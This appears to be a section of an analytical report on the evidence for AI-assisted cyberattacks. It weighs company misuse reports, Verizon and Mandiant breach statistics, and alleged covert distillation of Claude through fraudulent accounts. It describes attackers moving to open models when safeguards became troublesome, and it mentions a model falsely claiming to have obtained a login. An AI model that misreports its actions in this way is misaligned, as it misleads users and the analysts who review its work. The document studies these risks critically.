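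Lone hackers also stole large amounts of data before AI. In 2015 somebody using the name Phineas Fisher took about 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, and claimed to have worked alone. The new cases would support Anthropic's claim better if they showed that such attacks had become more common among people of ordinary skill.

Guru and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The technical skill of an account's user was only weakly related to the rest of the account's score.

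The score partly measures what Claude contributed, though, and Claude graded the technical skill. It doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded. The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used AI to prepare tools and other capabilities, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. So by March 2026, most attackers caught using Claude were still using it mainly for preparation.

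AI labour also can't give attackers the legal protection or the access to communications that a state has. The evidence supports the narrower claim that one person can now run an operation against dozens of ordinary companies, which used to take a team.

### What other companies report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) presents case studies of scams, covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". The company emphasises that malicious users combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of one operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

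Attackers may prefer Claude for hacking, or the two companies may look for different things or choose different cases to publish. The published cases are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

Google reported in May 2026 on an attack program that it believes criminals developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes how the program used a previously unknown flaw in a popular system management tool to bypass the second check at login. The criminals planned to use the program against many targets, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which fixed it.

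In this case, AI helped produce something new, whereas in most of Anthropic's cases it did familiar work faster. The evidence is also different, because Google found the attack tool itself and did not need to read anyone's conversations with a model. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

Microsoft (2026) writes in its yearly report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, that AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes". In *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, Geller (2026) adds that attackers are automating ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Some stages of an attack may take minutes, but the quickest complete intrusions in Anthropic's report took two to three hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run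 on AISI's hardest network took more than five hours.

### What developers can't see

Each AI company can observe only the use of its own models, and can report only the misuse it detects. A careful attacker who asks for a little help at a time may look like any other programmer, and someone who uses a stolen API key looks like the key's owner. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they do with it.

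Bans can push attackers towards such models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Klein says that some have switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. For example, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that the government of Mali ran on other models inside the country, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it. Anthropic's report that it disrupted an operation on its own service can therefore be true even if the operation continues elsewhere.

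Companies also publish only some of the cases they detect. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. Failed and clumsy attempts probably make up a much larger share of all misuse than of these reports.

Even when a developer detects an operation, it mostly sees the attackers' prompts and the model's responses, and may not see what happened on the victim's network. If the model falsely reports that it obtained a login, it can mislead both the attacker and an analyst who later reads the conversation. The analyst has to check with the victim, which may not know or may not want to say.

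The companies also have an interest in how people understand these events. A frightening report can make a company's model look powerful, and all four companies sell AI or security products to defenders. But the reports can also embarrass them. Anthropic had to admit that Claude did most of the work in a spying campaign, which it is unlikely to have invented to impress customers. The bias is more likely to be in emphasis, such as giving the 80 to 90 percent figure more prominence than the human work of building the system.

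### What breach statistics show

Yearly statistics on break-ins avoid some of these problems, because investigators count breaches whether or not the attackers used AI. The two best-known sources are Verizon, an American telecommunications company that collects data from many organisations, and Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, both cover 2025. The ransom figures come from Insurance Journal (2026), which quotes Verizon's report.

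| Measure | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a software flaw (Verizon) | 20% | 31% |
| Intrusions that began with a software flaw (Mandiant) | 33% | 32% |
| Intrusions that began with a phishing email (Mandiant) | 14% | 6% |
| Median time before discovery (Mandiant) | 11 days | 14 days |
| Victim found the first evidence itself (Mandiant) | 43% | 52% |
| Median ransom paid (Verizon) | $150,000 | $139,875 |

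#### Success rates

Neither source can show whether attacks have become more likely to succeed, because that would require a count of failed attempts. Verizon's ransom figures come closest. Nearly 70 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment fell slightly. However, these figures measure how well criminals can extort money after an attack, and do not cover spies who steal information without making a demand.

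Verizon found a large rise in the share of breaches involving software flaws, while Mandiant found almost no change. The two sources study different victims, so the rise may not be general.

In 2025, phishing emails started a much smaller share of the intrusions Mandiant investigated than before, although AI had made persuasive emails very easy to write. Kutscher attributes this partly to better filters. Attackers also turned to the telephone, and deceptive calls accounted for 11 percent of intrusions. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful emails, since other kinds of attack may have grown. Still, the experiments on click rates would have been a poor guide to how intrusions began that year.

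#### Speed

Some parts of an attack have become much faster, but AI isn't the obvious cause. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to the first group now installing the second group's software during the break-in, which needs planning more than AI.

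Attackers also exploit new software flaws sooner than they used to. Mandiant estimates that they did so on average 63 days after the patch was released in 2018 and 2019, five days after it in 2023, and seven days before it in 2025. Most of this drop had happened by 2023, when AI was much worse at finding flaws. However, Verizon says that AI is speeding up the exploitation of known flaws, and AI may well have contributed to the drop since then.

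A faster break-in may not matter much for espionage. Mandiant reported a median of 122 days before discovery, both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean remote workers. An intruder who has four months gains little by reaching the files in three hours instead of three days. Speed matters much more against the minority of organisations that investigate an alarm within hours.

#### Volume

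*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) counts more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, up from 12,195 in Verizon's previous report. The total depends on which organisations send Verizon their data, so the increase can't show that breaches nearly doubled.

The number of breaches also depends on what counts as one breach. The ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a single software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one breach or about 200. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, so the choice considerably affects the total.

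#### Data from before the strongest models

Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from basic human and technical failures. Verizon, which used some of Anthropic's data on misuse, likewise found that AI mainly helped attackers automate techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. It warned that this finding might already be out of date, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

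That warning was sensible, because the data end before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and before most of the operations in Anthropic's September report. Statistics for 2026 will be the first that could show a large effect, though a theft that takes months to discover may not appear until the following year's figures.

### Copying a model through its answers

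Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Breach statistics leave it out because the attacker doesn't break in.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the teacher answers question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

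where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. After millions of examples, the student also tends to answer new questions in the way the teacher would.

A teacher model's reasoning is more useful to a student model than its final answers, because it shows a method that the student can use on other problems. The final answer to a mathematics problem, for example, may be a single number. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic says several Chinese companies found ways to obtain the full text anyway.

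Developers often distil their own models, which is legitimate. Anthropic objects to companies that distil another developer's models secretly, without permission and through false accounts. In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this and gives these figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
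| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and reached almost 3 million exchanges on its busiest days. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic attributes all these campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but it hasn't published enough evidence for outsiders to check this.

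Neither Anthropic's report nor the coverage by CyberScoop and The Next Web includes a reply from any of the accused companies. In the same week, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Beijing rejected the American claims, which named six firms. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to suggest that their progress depends on its work.

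#### What the copy contains

Anthropic says that in its own research distillation brought large gains in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning by its own larger model. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by large-scale trial and error instead.

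The 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times as many as DeepSeek's examples. But not all of the exchanges would have been useful for training. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for help with its software and research, and that Zhipu used it to grade and clean data.

Copying works less well outside the subjects that the questions cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in their training data. Those models were trained on short answers, and training on long reasoning may carry over better. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the exchanges it is trained on concern those subjects.

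The teacher model's answers don't contain its weights, its training data or the code that trained it, so a rival would have to repeat the distillation for each new model. But a company that only wants a good product may not care how the teacher was trained, and it can use distillation instead of theft.

The law is less clear than it is for an ordinary burglary. Studying a product is usually lawful, and an answer that any customer can get is hardly secret. The hidden reasoning more plausibly qualifies for legal protection, and using false identities and stolen credit cards looks like misrepresentation.

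#### Customers' secrets

Distillation also exposed information unrelated to AI training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One request contained the full specifications and strategic goals of a Chinese technology company's main AI project. Others contained working logins for a Russian government database linked to the Ministry of Defence, and internal code from several large Chinese companies.

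None of these customers had chosen to send anything to an American company, and nobody had to deceive or bribe their staff. Anthropic presumably learned what the requests contained because it was investigating the accounts. Similar leaks could become more common as more people use AI at work. Verizon found that the share of employees who frequently use AI tools rose from 15 to 45 percent in a year, and that unapproved tools had become the third most common source of non-malicious data leaks.
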